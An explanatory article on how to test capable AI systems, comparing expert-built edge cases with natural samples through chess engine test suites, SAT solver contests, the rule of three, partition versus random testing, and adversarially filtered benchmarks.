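# Expert-built edge cases and natural samples as tests of highly capable AI systems

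## What are expert-built edge cases, and what is a natural distribution?

An *expert-built edge case* is a test input that a person with domain knowledge designs to expose a suspected weakness in an AI system. Evaluators can instead draw inputs from the system's *natural distribution*, meaning the inputs it receives in ordinary use and how often each occurs. Developers of game programs, logic solvers and chatbots have used both kinds of test.

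In 2017 the Penrose Institute publicised a chess position in which White has a king and four pawns against a queen, two rooks, three bishops and five pawns. ChessBase's *A chess problem holds the key to human consciousness* reports the institute's statement that scientists constructed it to confound a chess computer. Counting material alone suggests that Black wins easily. But Black's queen and rooks are stuck behind the pawns, and all three bishops are on dark squares, so they can never attack a king that stays on light squares. White can keep moving the king until fifty moves have passed without a capture or a pawn move, which is a draw under the rules. The mathematician Roger Penrose, in an explanation reprinted in Futility Closet's *Black and White* (2020), adds that Black can hold the draw too, by keeping the bishops together so that the white king never captures one. The position is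 legal, but hardly any ordinary game would reach it, because two of the bishops must be promoted pawns.

*Experimental Results for the Opening Positions*, which gives results for the chess program DarkThought, includes 51 positions from after the seventh move of real games and 55 from after the fourteenth. In a typical seventh-move position, most of the pieces are still on the board, several moves may be playable, and nobody designed the position to trip anyone up. A program that misjudges such positions will do worse in real games, but misjudging the Penrose position may not hurt its results. In *Penrose Puzzle*, a thread on a forum for chess programmers, a contributor noted that a special detector for locked-in pieces would solve the puzzle in a fraction of a second, but guessed that it would make the program play worse overall. The contributor added that every strong engine would draw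 the position anyway.

### Failure rate, coverage, overfitting and saturation

A *failure rate* is the share of inputs from a stated distribution on which the system fails. Let p(x) be the frequency of an input x, and let f(x) be 1 if the system fails on x and 0 if it succeeds. The failure rate is the sum of p(x) · f(x) over all inputs. An input that never occurs has p(x) = 0, so failing on it doesn't change the rate. A result such as "fails on 80% of the puzzles" is a failure rate only over those puzzles, which someone chose. To estimate the rate in ordinary use, an evaluator takes a *natural sample*, which is a set of inputs drawn at random from the natural distribution, and calculates the share on which the system fails.

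*Coverage* is how many of the possible failures a set of tests could reveal. Tests that people write cover the failures their writers thought of. OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026) lists this as one of the main difficulties with targeted safety tests, since each new kind of bad behaviour needs a new test and someone has to know beforehand which harm to measure. A large natural sample needs less foresight, but it can miss rare failures. OpenAI does not expect its sampling method to measure behaviours that occur in fewer than 1 in 200,000 messages. A *tail risk* is a failure that is serious enough to matter but too rare to appear in any sample of feasible size.

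*Overfitting* is improvement on the test cases that does not carry over to similar cases outside the test. *Proper Engine Testing*, a guide for chess programmers, warns that helping on the few positions its author tried does not prove that a new feature works. A whole field can overfit too. *Competitions and Empirical Evaluations in Automated Reasoning*, by Fichte, Järvisalo and colleagues, reports on an October 2025 seminar at which Malte Helmert described the contests for planning programs, which work out sequences of actions. Helmert considered a problem domain "effectively burned" once a contest has used it and everyone knows it.

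A test is *saturated* when it no longer separates systems, because nearly all score at the top or, in games, because every match ends in a draw. In *When AI Benchmarks Plateau*, Akhtar and colleagues (2026) call a benchmark saturated when the leading models' scores are statistically alike and close to the highest that the benchmark allows in practice. They call it stagnated if the leaders are tied well below that ceiling. They also compute a saturation index between 0 and 1, by default from the top five scores. *Limits of Reliability and Scaling in Language Models* (2026) gives their cut-off for very high saturation as 0.9.

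MMLU, a multiple-choice exam across dozens of academic subjects, is a familiar example of a test that has become too easy to distinguish leading models. Several of them score above 90%, and *Benchmark-Based Comparative Assessment of Publicly Benchmarked Indian Foundation Models* (2026) found no MMLU score in the developers' reports on GPT-5.6 and Claude Opus 5. A missing score is only weak evidence that a benchmark has become too easy, since developers may also drop one because of its cost or because the results make their models look bad.

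### Origin and selection

Test inputs differ in origin, which is whether somebody invented them or found them in use, and in selection, which is whether the evaluator took them at random or picked them for their difficulty. These are separate choices, but people often conflate them by describing tests as "hard" or "realistic".

*Diversifying AI* (Zahavy, Veeriah and colleagues, 2023) includes a "Challenge set" of 15 chess puzzles, drawn from mixed sources, that trick modern engines. One is a study composed by Troitsky in 1916, in which White has five bishops, all on dark squares, and must find a long forced mate. Another comes from a game between Topalov and Shirov at Linares in 1998, which Black wins with an unconventional sacrifice that engines have trouble finding. Only the 1998 position is evidence that this kind of difficulty occurs in real games.

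Crossing the two choices gives four kinds of input:

| | Picked for difficulty | Taken at random |
|---|---|---|
| **Invented** | Expert-built edge case, e.g. the Penrose position | Randomly generated input, e.g. a random logical formula |
| **Found in use** | Mined hard case, e.g. a puzzle from a real game | Natural sample, e.g. a random draw from a month of ordinary games |

A *mined hard case* is a real input that someone picked out because some system failed on it or because it looked difficult. Lichess, a free chess website, has mined 6,057,356 puzzles from 600 million analysed games, or about one per hundred games. Its software re-examined interesting positions with the chess engine Stockfish and kept sequences in which every move of the solution is the only good one (except for mates in one). The positions all come from real games, but the share of puzzles a program gets wrong is not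 its failure rate in play, because the filter has removed nearly all other positions. Lichess also publishes the games themselves in monthly files, and games drawn at random from one of those files would be a natural sample.

SAT solvers provide the clearest example of random generation. A *SAT solver* is a program that takes a formula built from true-or-false variables and either finds values that make the formula true or proves that none exist. Many industrial tools use them. In *The International SAT Solver Competitions*, Järvisalo, Le Berre and colleagues describe three categories of contest formula. Application formulas encode practical problems and can contain tens of millions of variables. Crafted formulas are usually small and often designed to be difficult for solvers. Random formulas are generated uniformly at random, so theorists can characterise them completely. Size is a poor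 guide to difficulty. In the 2011 contest, no solver solved one crafted formula with 141 variables within the time limit, while at least one solved an application formula with 10 million.

SMT-COMP, a related contest for solvers that also handle statements about things like numbers and arrays, has separate rules for origin and selection. Under its *Benchmark Selection*, a script draws 200 formulas at random for each division, where possible 170 industrial, 20 crafted and 10 randomly generated. Before the draw, the organisers remove any formula that all of the previous year's solvers got right within five seconds, as long as enough others remain. The industrial formulas therefore have a natural origin, but the selection favours difficult ones.

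Another way to get inputs is *adversarial search*, an automatic procedure that looks for inputs on which a given system fails. A program, rather than an expert or a user, produces the inputs by trying candidates on the system and building on those that harm its performance most. Zahavy and colleagues mention that superhuman Go programs have proved vulnerable to this kind of attack. Because the search fits its inputs to one system, separate tests are needed to show whether they also defeat other systems.

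### What "natural" means in each domain

A *game engine* is a program that plays a game such as chess or Go by searching ahead through possible moves and evaluating the resulting positions. AlphaZero, built by Google DeepMind, does this with a neural network trained by *self-play*, meaning games against itself. The network proposes moves and estimates the likely result, and the search explores where those moves lead. Zahavy and colleagues report that AlphaZero is about 1,000 points weaker on the *Elo* scale without the search. The difference between two players' Elo ratings predicts their expected score against each other, and a player rated 1,000 points lower is expected to score roughly one point in three hundred games.

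Chess Programming Wiki's *Engine Testing* gives two ways to check a new feature: test positions, and matches against other engines. Matches from common openings are closest to ordinary use, but engines that start from the same position tend to repeat the same moves. One programmer, in *testing & duplicate games*, counted 112,642 test games and found that only 31% were unique. Testers therefore supply a list of openings, which someone has to choose. The *Silver Openings Suite* includes nine Sicilian Defences, roughly in line with that opening's share of a database of 4.5 million games. Its compiler adjusted the proportions slightly for variety and removed any position from which several top engines all chose the same continuation. Some later lists depart much further from ordinary play by deliberately favouring one side.

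For SAT solvers, natural inputs are formulas from real projects. In hardware verification, engineers translate a question such as "can this chip design reach a faulty state within so many steps?" into a formula for a solver. UBC's *SAT benchmarks used in automated algorithm configuration* lists one such set, with 382 formulas for tuning a solver and 383 held back for testing, a standard guard against overfitting. Still, benchmark libraries are not random samples of industrial work. Panellists at the seminar that Fichte and colleagues describe said that existing sets often come from areas where current tools already do well, or from a small circle of contributors, and that a different mix of formulas can change how solvers rank.

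A *proof assistant* is a program in which people write mathematics in a formal language so that a small trusted component, the kernel, can check every step. In Lean, a widely used proof assistant, a mathematician can type the word "sorry" where a proof is still missing and come back later. Letson, Sarra and colleagues (2026), in *SorryDB*, collected 5,663 of these gaps from 78 active projects to test AI provers. They wanted an alternative to benchmarks of competition problems, which they consider "essentially saturated".

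Most of these gaps are work that people had left for themselves or for colleagues, which is about as natural as a theorem-proving test gets. But the sample still reflects choices, because Letson and colleagues favoured recent gaps and a wide spread of projects when they picked 1,000 for their experiments. Gaps from software tools for Lean users make up 2% of the full collection but 8.5% of the sample, while gaps from projects that are themselves benchmarks or sets of competition problems make up 14% of the collection but about 5% of the sample. Changing these proportions would change a prover's score even if the prover stayed the same.

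In *red teaming*, a group of people or programs, called a *red team*, tries to make a system misbehave so that its developers can fix the weakness. For a chatbot, the corresponding natural distribution is its conversations with real users. OpenAI analysed about 1.3 million ChatGPT conversations from August 2025 to March 2026, with identifying details removed. To preview a new model, it takes past conversations, deletes the old model's reply and has the new model write another. The sample leaves out users who don't let the company use their data to improve its models, and they may well ask for different things.

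Ordinary use also changes over time. OpenAI cautions that past conversations may not match what people do after a product change, a new tool or a world event, or at another time of year. A system can also change its own distribution. Professional chess players changed their style under AlphaZero's influence, so a sample of games from before its arrival does not quite represent the play a chess program faces now.

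### Why very capable systems make the choice harder

A hundred ordinary inputs will reveal plenty of failures in a weak system, so nobody needs to design test cases for it. As the system improves, it fails less often on ordinary inputs, and a natural sample has to grow in proportion to catch even a few failures. Designed cases then become more attractive, but they also become scarcer. Zahavy and colleagues observe that chess positions that confuse computers get rarer over the years.

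Writing the cases also takes more work as systems become more capable. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, states in the title of one of its reports that the model capabilities relevant to AI research and development "are getting harder to measure". If a system can already do work that takes a skilled person a full day, an expert may need days to write a single harder test item, and a second expert may need as long to confirm the answer.

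The effort needed to check an answer depends heavily on the domain. When a SAT solver finds that a formula can be true, it also outputs values that make it true, and anyone can check them by substitution. Lean's kernel can check a proof that no human has read. No comparable checker exists for a chatbot's medical advice or a long piece of agent work, so a person or another model has to judge it, and both can be wrong.

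However, an author does not always have to be stronger than the system. The Penrose position is a useful test because an argument about the colours of squares settles it, so even a player who would lose to any engine can be certain of the answer. Crafted formulas can work the same way when their author knows from how they were built whether a solution exists. In both cases the author has a definite idea of where the program is weak and an independent way to know the right answer, but red teams often have to work without either.

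## What can each kind of test prove about failures?

Suppose an evaluator draws n inputs at random from a system's ordinary use, and the system handles all of them correctly. The failure rate may still be above zero, since the sample may have missed the inputs that cause trouble. Call the true rate θ. One random input passes with probability 1 − θ, so n independent inputs all pass with probability (1 − θ)ⁿ. To find the highest rate that is still reasonably compatible with a clean sample, set this probability to 5%:

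(1 − θ)ⁿ = 0.05

Taking logarithms gives n · ln(1 − θ) = ln 0.05 ≈ −3. For small θ, ln(1 − θ) ≈ −θ, so θ ≈ 3/n. This is the *rule of three*: if n random inputs produce no failures, the 95% upper bound on the failure rate is about 3/n. If the true rate were above that bound, the chance of seeing no failures would be less than 5%.

Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues (1995), in *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred*, recommended the rule to surgeons, who might take a complication rate of zero at face value. A surgeon who has done 100 operations without a death can rule out only death rates above about 3%.

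The 3/n bound holds only if the inputs are independent and someone notices every failure. Duplicate test games played by a chess program don't count as extra trials. If the person or model grading a chatbot's replies catches only half of the bad ones, the bound doubles to 6/n.

The same formula gives the chance of catching a rare failure. If a failure occurs once in 10 million inputs, a sample of 1 million contains at least one with probability 1 − (1 − 10⁻⁷)^1,000,000, which is about 1 − e^(−0.1), or 9.5%. Williams, Sheahan and colleagues use these numbers in *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* to illustrate a limit of OpenAI's method of replaying past conversations with a new model. If the sample did contain one failure, the observed rate would be one in a million, ten times the true rate.

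### 300 designed inputs or 30 million random ones

An expert can sometimes avoid the need for such a large sample. If 1 in 100,000 messages to a chatbot is about drug doses for people with kidney disease, and the chatbot gives a dangerous answer to 1% of those, then 1 in 10 million messages gets a dangerous answer of this type. By the rule of three, an evaluator would need about 30 million random messages for a 95% chance of seeing one.

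A pharmacist who suspects the weakness can write messages of this kind directly. The failure rate among them is 1%, so about 3/0.01 = 300 are enough for the same 95% chance. The 30 million random messages would also contain about 300 questions on this subject, but the pharmacist skips all the others, which are irrelevant to this failure.

The saving depends on the pharmacist's suspicion being right. If the chatbot's weakness is in doses for children, 300 messages about kidney disease may miss it, whereas the random sample covers both subjects. The pharmacist's messages must also resemble the ones patients send. A pharmacist may write neater or trickier questions than a worried patient would, and the chatbot's failure rate on them may be quite different from 1%.

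If 3 of the 300 replies are dangerous, the 95% confidence interval for the failure rate on such questions runs from about 0.2% to 2.9%. The pharmacist's test doesn't measure how often the chatbot's users get a dangerous reply, because that also depends on how often they ask such questions. A 1% failure rate produces one dangerous reply per 100,000 messages if these questions make up 1 in 1,000 messages, but only one per billion if they make up 1 in 10 million.

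To get from the 300 cases to a rate, the evaluator has to weight the results by the share of traffic that such questions make up. This share is often much easier to find than the failure rate, because the evaluator only has to count the questions, not judge the answers. A million logged messages would contain about ten questions of this kind, enough for a rough estimate. Importance sampling, which deliberately oversamples some inputs and then corrects for it, relies on the same kind of weighting. The result is only this one subject's contribution to the overall failure rate, and the system could do better or much worse on the rest of the traffic.

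The choice of test also depends on cost. *On the Efficiency of Automated Testing* assigns a fixed analysis cost to each systematically selected input and calculates how high that cost must be before random testing is more efficient. In the example here, the random sample would be cheaper only if a designed message cost more than 100,000 times as much as a random one. Grading widens that margin in practice, because a person or a machine would have to judge 30 million replies.

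### Random testing against partition testing

Software engineers long argued over a closely related choice, between *partition testing* and *random testing*. In partition testing, a tester divides the possible inputs into classes, based on the program's specification, its code or a programmer's worries, and tries one or more from each. In random testing, the tester draws at random from all the inputs together. In *Proportional sampling strategy*, Chen, Tse and Yu (2001) trace the dispute to two textbooks of the late 1970s. One called random testing probably the poorest method of all, and the other recommended it for a program's final tests.

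Duran and Ntafos compared partition testing with random testing by simulation in 1984. They created 25 classes of input. Each class had a 2% chance of a failure rate above 98% and otherwise had a failure rate below 4.9%. Partition testing took one input from each class, while random testing took 25 at random from all the inputs. Hamlet and Taylor (1990), in *Partition Testing Does Not Inspire Confidence*, repeated the exercise with many variations. In one of their simulations with the original settings, partition testing had a 68% chance of finding at least one failure, and random testing had a 58% chance. They note that 32 random tests would do as well on average as the 25 partition tests.

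Hamlet and Taylor thought the set-up might be unfair to partition testing. Its average failure rate was about 4%, far too high for a released program, and it assumed no connection between how rare a class was and how often it failed. When they made the failure-prone classes rarer in random inputs, the gap grew to 71% against 48%. They also tried a model with one exposed class and 24 "hidden" classes, which random inputs seldom reach, while holding the overall failure rate constant. Partition testing was clearly better when each hidden class had at least a 1% chance of failing on every input. When that chance fell to 0.1%, random testing was significantly better, because partition testing used nearly all its tests on classes with few failures.

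They concluded that partition testing has an advantage only when it samples more heavily where failures are likely. Dividing the inputs neatly or covering every feature of a program does little by itself. So they proposed "suspicion testing", which concentrates on suspect code, such as code written by the least experienced programmer, code that has failed before, and code that makes one of its designers uneasy.

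Weyuker and Jeng compared partition testing with random testing mathematically in 1991. As Chen and colleagues summarise the result, partition testing does well when it groups the failing inputs into a separate class, and can do many times worse than random testing when it doesn't. A small example shows both outcomes. A program has 1,000 equally likely inputs, of which 20 fail, and a tester can run only two tests.

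| Where the two tests go | Chance of finding a failure |
|---|---|
| Both anywhere | 3.96% |
| One among the 20 failing inputs, one among the other 980 | 100% |
| One among 10 inputs that all work, one among the other 990 | 2.02% |
| One in each half, with all 20 failing inputs in the same half | 4.00% |
| One in each half, with 10 failing inputs in each | 3.96% |

The second row shows an expert with a correct theory. In the third row, a wrong theory wastes one of the two tests and roughly halves the chance of success. With 50 classes, 49 of them tiny and harmless, the tester would waste 49 of 50 tests.

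The last two rows illustrate Weyuker and Jeng's theorem that partition testing is never worse than random testing if all classes are the same size and get the same number of tests. Chen and Yu later extended this to classes of different sizes, as long as each gets tests in proportion to its size. This *proportional sampling* is safe for a tester who has no idea where the failures are. But it rules out the pharmacist's method, since a class that makes up 1 in 100,000 inputs would get one test in every 100,000.

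*A Statistical Assessment of Some Software Testing Strategies* (1998) disputes part of the case against partition testing, arguing that some earlier conclusions about its inefficiency are incorrect. But the disagreement is partly about the purpose of testing. Hamlet and Taylor distinguish looking for failures from gaining confidence in a program, and most of their criticism concerns confidence. To be 99% confident that a program fails less than once in a million uses, a tester needs to run about 4.6 million inputs drawn from ordinary use without a failure (ln 0.01 ≈ −4.6). Running one test in each of 100 classes without a failure supports only the claim that the failure rate is below about 1 in 25, however well the classes are chosen.

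The same paper takes the opposite view of catastrophic failures, which may be so rare that nobody sees one until it is too late. Hamlet and Taylor call partition testing "the only way to attack them". They add that such tests lose most of their value once programmers have fixed the faults they exposed. Passing them afterwards shows that those faults are gone, but gives little evidence about any others.

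Finding more failures doesn't always make a program more reliable. *Evaluating Testing Methods by Delivered Reliability* (Frankl, Hamlet and colleagues, 1998) compared testing methods by how often a program would fail after its programmers had fixed everything the tests found. If one team fixes ten faults that each affect one use in a billion, and another fixes a single fault that affects one use in 10,000, the second team has reduced the failure rate by 10,000 times as much. Random samples of ordinary use tend to find the frequent faults first. But the paper counted all failures as equally serious, and the case for expert-built tests is strongest where one rare failure does far more harm than thousands of common ones.

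### How much reliability can testing establish?

Aircraft engineers ran into the limits of random testing early on, because regulators wanted fewer than one catastrophic failure per billion hours of flight. That limit is less strict than it sounds. Littlewood and Strigini (1993) point out in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems* that, at that rate, a fleet of 1,000 aircraft would still have about a 10% chance of at least one such failure over 30 years.

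In *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, Butler and Finelli calculated how long a direct test would take. They considered a system with a one-in-a-billion chance of failing during a ten-hour flight, which means one failure per 10 billion hours on average. Reaching that many hours would take about 1.14 million years with a single copy, or 114 years with 10,000 copies running side by side. These times are minimums, because observing only one failure leaves the rate very uncertain.

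Littlewood and Strigini reached a similar result in a different way. They asked what an observer with no previous opinion about a program should believe after it has run for t₀ hours without failing. Under their assumptions, the probability that it runs for another t hours without failing is t₀/(t₀ + t), so it has an even chance of lasting another t₀ hours. After 1,000 hours without failure, the observer can be 95% sure only that the program will last about another 53. The observer would need to see a billion hours without failure to expect an even chance of a billion more.

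Fixing each fault as it appears would be too slow a way to reach the aircraft standard, judging by an experimental program that Butler and Finelli examined. Its failure rate fell from 98% of inputs to 0.08% as its programmers removed bugs. If the trend continued, they would have to remove 23 bugs to meet the standard, and finding the last one would take about 340,000 years. The faults that cause the most failures are found first, so each later one takes longer to find and removing it improves the program less.

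Hard test cases don't solve this problem. A bridge that holds twice its normal traffic will generally hold its normal traffic too, but Littlewood and Strigini argue that software usually lacks this continuity. A program fails on particular combinations of events, and there may be no scale of "stress" on which one input is harder than another. They therefore consider stress tests of software more useful for debugging than for measuring dependability. Similarly, an AI system that solves a set of very difficult problems may still fail on an easy one that its examiners didn't think to include.

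The limits vary between systems because they depend on the number of independent inputs. Hours matter only because an aircraft's control software receives inputs continuously. Butler and Finelli calculated that a system that gets one input a month could meet their target after 16 days of testing, if each test took a tenth of a second. In *Validation of ultra-high dependability…*, Littlewood and Strigini (2011) wrote that cheaper computers had made much longer tests feasible, and that they had never meant to set a fixed numerical limit. But they warned that as the sample grows, other doubts become more important, such as whether the test set-up is realistic and whether the program that checks the answers is correct. For a chatbot, 3 billion simulated conversations may become affordable well before anyone has a grader that can reliably spot one bad reply among them.

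### Test items that one model fails

Evaluators also use tests to compare systems, and the way they select hard cases can distort the comparison. Suppose three models answer the same 1,000 questions. Models A and B each get 100 wrong, including 40 that both miss. Model C gets 200 wrong, including only 30 of the 100 that A missed. If an evaluator makes the test harder by keeping only the questions A got wrong, A scores 0%, B scores 60% and C scores 70%. The weakest model now ranks first, and A is far behind B even though they did equally well on the full set.

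C benefits because it makes different mistakes from A. The evaluator removed every question that A gets right and C gets wrong, so the test leaves out most of C's weaknesses.

Language researchers argued about this in 2020 and 2021. Models had begun to match or beat human scores on the standard tests of reading and reasoning, but experts could still easily find simple questions that the models got wrong. The developers of Dynabench, a platform for building tests, wanted people to write questions that fool a reference model. In documentation quoted in *What Will it Take to Fix Benchmarking in Natural Language Understanding?* (Bowman and Dahl, 2021), they argued that fixed benchmarks saturate, contain artifacts that models can exploit, and invite overfitting. A test stays hard if people keep writing questions against the newest model.

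Bowman and Dahl agreed about the problems but disagreed with the remedy of choosing test examples that a reference model gets wrong. They argued that a model can top such a test by making different errors from the reference model instead of fewer, and that researchers might even be tempted to train on different data to achieve this. Choosing examples this way can also remove whole skills from the test if the reference model already handles them well. Bowman and Dahl preferred larger, more carefully checked tests that cover the full range of a task.

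Tests written by experts are useful for diagnosing a particular weakness, but they may be a poor basis for a broad benchmark because researchers tend to write about phenomena that their field already studies. Natural questions have a different drawback, because people tend to ask a product only what they think it can answer.

Phang, Chen and colleagues (2021) tested the objection experimentally in *Adversarially Constructed Evaluation Sets Are More Challenging, but May Not Be Fair*. Bowman was a co-author, so the test was not independent, but the experiments were extensive. The researchers took four existing language datasets and 18 models, and used each model in turn as the adversary, the model used to identify questions that were too easy. They trained many simple classifiers on the adversary's internal representation of the questions, removed the questions that most of the classifiers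 answered correctly, and repeated this until few more were removed.

Filtering with stronger adversaries generally produced harder tests. On MNLI, where models decide whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither, most models scored between 80% and 90% on the full set. After filtering with the strongest adversary, none scored above 45%, and guessing would give about 33%. The order of the models changed with the adversary, and a model did especially badly when it shared its origin with the adversary. The filter also disproportionately kept questions on which human annotators disagreed, so the ranking depended heavily on questions with disputed answers.

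Some of the reshuffling may be noise. When every model is close to guessing, a few lucky answers can move one up several places. On two datasets of multiple-choice questions about everyday situations, where scores stayed well above chance, the stronger models still tended to rank higher. Phang and colleagues also examined two datasets that people had written to fool particular models. They found signs of the same bias against those models, though two datasets are too few to confirm it. The evidence supports Bowman and Dahl's point that a score on an adversarial test depends partly on which model the questions were meant to defeat, but Phang and colleagues did not conclude that researchers should give up such tests.

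Retesting a chatbot on its past failures can also mislead, because it can answer the same question differently each time. Suppose a chatbot has a random 1% chance of failing on any question, and an evaluator collects the 100 failures from 10,000 questions. If the evaluator asks those 100 questions again, the unchanged chatbot will fail on about one. A developer who had changed something in the meantime might believe the change had fixed 99% of the problem.

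An expert who writes cases from a theory, and keeps them whether or not a current model fails, avoids both of these problems. Both return if the expert tries each draft on one model and discards the ones it passes. To compare systems using adversarial questions, Bowman and Dahl suggest holding a competition in which people try to defeat each system, then comparing how hard it is to find valid questions that each one fails.

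## Do test positions show how strong a chess engine is?

Chess engines have ratings from the games they play, so their results on test positions can be checked directly against those ratings. Regan notes in *Rating Computer Science Via Chess* that early designers of chess machines had few chances to test them against the best humans and wanted to forecast their ratings. A set of positions with known best moves was a quick way to make that forecast.

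Ivan Bratko and Danny Kopec devised a well-known early set of 24 test positions in 1982. Half are tactical and half are about pawn levers, which are pawn moves that challenge the opponent's pawns. According to Kopec Chess Services' *Test Information*, the person or program has two minutes per position and lists up to four moves in order of preference. The best move earns a full point as first choice, half a point as second choice and less after that. A table converts the total into a rating, and the highest rating is "2400+", for 17 points or more.

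About ten years later, Benn and Kopec gave the test to six commercial programs (*The Bratko-Kopec Test Recalibrated*). Four of them also had ratings on the Swedish list, where each rating is based on hundreds of games.

| Program | Points out of 24 | Rating from the test | Swedish rating |
|---|---|---|---|
| M-Chess | 15 | 2300 | 2127 |
| Zarkov 2.5 | 13 | 2200 | 2018 |
| CM3000 | 13 | 2200 | 1938 |
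| Excel 68000 | 12.25 | 2150 | 1915 |

The test ratings were 170 to 260 points too high. Benn and Kopec thought this mattered little, since a new conversion table would fix it. They stressed that the test ranked the programs in the same order as the Swedish list. But with only four programs, a random ranking would agree this well about one time in twelve, and two programs that tied on the test were 80 points apart on the Swedish list. The absolute scores also differed considerably from those in T. A. Marsland's earlier re-examination of the test.

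Benn and Kopec acknowledged that programmers might have tuned their programs to the test's 24 positions. M-Chess solved all 12 tactical positions but only 3 of the 12 lever positions, so the tactical half could not show any further improvement in that program. ChessBase's *IM Daniel Kopec dies at 62* describes the test as having lost its significance.

*Win at Chess*, a 1945 book of 300 positions by Fred Reinfeld, became another standard test, but it saturated early. Lang and Smith reported in *A Test Suite for Chess Programs* (1993) that the chess machine Deep Thought had solved 297 of 299 positions. At scores this high, mistakes in the answers also start to matter. Over years of use, people had found one wrong answer in the book and 24 positions with a second solution, though most of these were not serious.

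Lang and Smith considered 24 positions too few and scanned 5,551 from about 25 sources, mostly chess books. They guessed that 2–3% of their questions were faulty but thought this harmless as long as no program could score 80%.

Most of these sets were mainly tactical. Around 2008, Dann Corbit and Swaminathan Natarajan began the Strategic Test Suite to test longer-term understanding. It grew to 1,500 positions, 100 for each of 15 themes such as knight outposts and king activity, according to jomega's *Strategic Test Suite (STS)*. The suite gives partial credit. In one position described on rebel13.nl, the best move is worth 10 points and three others are worth 9, 7 and 2. The strongest engines of the time supplied these values. In *STS re-re-re-re-re-visited*, Corbit later estimated that newer hardware and software together were about a million times stronger than those used to analyse the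 positions, so when a modern engine disagrees with the answer key, the key may be wrong.

### How closely do solving scores follow ratings?

In *STS*, Uski compared engines' total scores on the Strategic Test Suite, which then had ten themes, with their ratings on three lists of 25 to 38 engines. The correlations were between 0.77 and 0.80. These are strong for a test that involves no games, but a correlation of 0.78 means that the scores account for only about 60% of the variation in ratings. If the ratings on a list have a standard deviation of 150 points, a rating predicted from the test will typically be off by around 95 points.

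The correlations for the themes ranged from 0.32, for open files and diagonals, to 0.69, for bishop against knight. Natarajan concluded that the themes with the highest correlations were the ones where an improvement would really matter. This doesn't follow. Strong engines may handle bishops and knights well only because they do most things well. And with so few engines, some of the spread between themes is probably due to chance.

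Other suites gave ratings directly, and these ratings could differ a lot. BBChess' *EPD test 03.08.2005* (2005) lists ratings of 2355, 2371 and 2575 for a single program on three such suites. Lang and Smith describe a test by the researcher Jens Nielsen that predicted the Swedish ratings of 46 computers with a standard error of about 80 points, but its prediction for Deep Thought was 379 points too low. Lang and Smith suspected that Nielsen's points system worked only in the narrow range of strength that included most of the computers.

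These errors are tolerable for a buyer who wants to know roughly how good a program is, but much too large for a developer deciding whether to keep a small change. PavelChess writes in *UHO openings contain many too imbalanced positions* that a good change to Stockfish, the strongest engine, typically adds 0.5 to 2 Elo. Correlations across a whole rating list also make the tests look more accurate than they are, because the list includes engines hundreds of points apart.

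Some developers tuned their programs on test positions. Lang and Smith report that Don Dailey and Larry Kaufman adjusted the search in their program Socrates II so that it would solve positions faster that it could already solve. Socrates II won that year's ACM computer chess championship, though nobody can tell how much the tuning contributed. The developer of another engine, Arasan, spent years tuning it to solve more positions and later judged this "largely wasted effort".

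### Why can a weaker engine solve more positions?

In *More details from test suites*, matthewlai, the developer of the Giraffe engine, describes a bug that improved test results but weakened play. Engines don't have time to examine every line of play, so they *prune*, or skip, moves that look hopeless. Futility pruning, a common method, skips a move if the player is so far behind in material that the move seems unable to help. The developer forgot to reverse the sign of the material score when the side to move changed, which made the pruning close to random. The number of solved positions went "way up", while playing strength fell by at least 500 Elo. An engine rated 500 Elo below its opponent can expect to score about 5% of the points.

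His explanation is that skipping so many moves let the engine look further ahead, so it was more often lucky enough to find the deep, hidden solutions in test positions. Skipping moves also made it overlook simple replies in games.

This evidence is anecdotal, since the post gives no solving scores from before and after the bug and no record of the games behind the 500 points. But a second developer had a similar experience on a smaller scale. Langeveld (2004), in *Puzzled about testsuites*, ran the LCT2 suite on two versions of an engine. The version without any knowledge of king safety or mobility scored 2445 and the fuller version scored 2420, yet the first was more than 100 Elo weaker in play. Langeveld suspected there might be a bug. The 25-point difference was smaller than the 30 points LCT2 gives for one quickly solved position.

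A test suite usually gives every wrong move a zero. Suppose a strong engine scores the five available moves at 300, 5, 5, 0 and −500, in hundredths of a pawn. The first wins a knight and the last loses a rook. An engine that plays a second-best move gets the same mark as one that loses the rook. A change that made an engine solve 20 more positions out of 200 but blunder in 10 more would therefore look like an improvement.

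In a game, blunders matter more, because one bad move can undo everything the good ones achieved. If an engine has a 1% chance of a losing blunder on each move, it will make at least one in 33% of 40-move games. At 2%, that rises to 55%. Positions that call for a brilliant sacrifice come up much less often, and an engine that misses one may still play a good game. For the same reason, Jean-Marc Alliot's ranking of world champions models both how often a player errs and how large the errors are, as ChessBase describes in *Ranking chess players according to the quality of their moves*.

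The Giraffe developer built a test that penalizes bad moves. He took 500 random positions from a database of games, at most one per game, and had Stockfish score every legal move. An engine's penalty is how much worse its move scores than the best one. He left out tactical puzzles because they would probably encourage risky pruning. The positions were a natural sample, although they came from human games rather than the engines' own.

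Among the seven engines he tried, Stockfish had the lowest average penalty, at 25 hundredths of a pawn, and Giraffe had the highest, at 65. Stockfish had an advantage because the answer key also came from Stockfish. RobboLito found the best move in 287 positions and Crafty in 263, but their average penalties were almost the same, at 31.0 and 31.3. Even so, counting best moves would have put all seven engines in the same order as the penalty did. For engines without a serious bug, choosing ordinary positions may matter at least as much as how the moves are scored. He expected the version with the bug to do very badly on such a test, but reported no result for it.

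Even a good set of test positions doesn't show how an engine divides its time over a whole game, as CRoberson pointed out in *Need STS data*. It is also small. Muller, in *Why testing on only 80 positions is no good*, defines an engine's strength as its average performance over an astronomically large number of positions, which a tester can only sample. Playing whole games is the obvious way to sample them, since the engines then produce the positions themselves.

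### How does Fishtest decide whether a change helps?

If one version of an engine is d Elo points stronger than another, its expected score per game, counting a draw as half a point, is

E = 1 / (1 + 10^(−d/400))

An engine rated 200 Elo points above its opponent has an expected score of 76%. A 2-point lead gives only 50.29%, which is hard to distinguish from luck. If half the games are draws and each game is independent, it takes about 60,000 games for the lead to reach twice its standard error.

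Stockfish's developers run such matches on Fishtest, a system that spreads the games over volunteers' computers. Stockfish's *Statistical Methods and Algorithms in Fishtest* sets out the method, which works roughly as follows:

1. The new version plays the old one twice from the same opening, once with White and once with Black.
2. Fishtest records the two games together as a pair, in which the new version gets 0, ½, 1, 1½ or 2 points.
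3. It compares two hypotheses about the new version, for example that it is no stronger and that it is 2 points stronger. It calculates how probable all the results so far would be under each, divides the second probability by the first and takes the logarithm.
4. If this number reaches about 2.94, the change passes. If it falls to −2.94, the change fails. Otherwise the match goes on.

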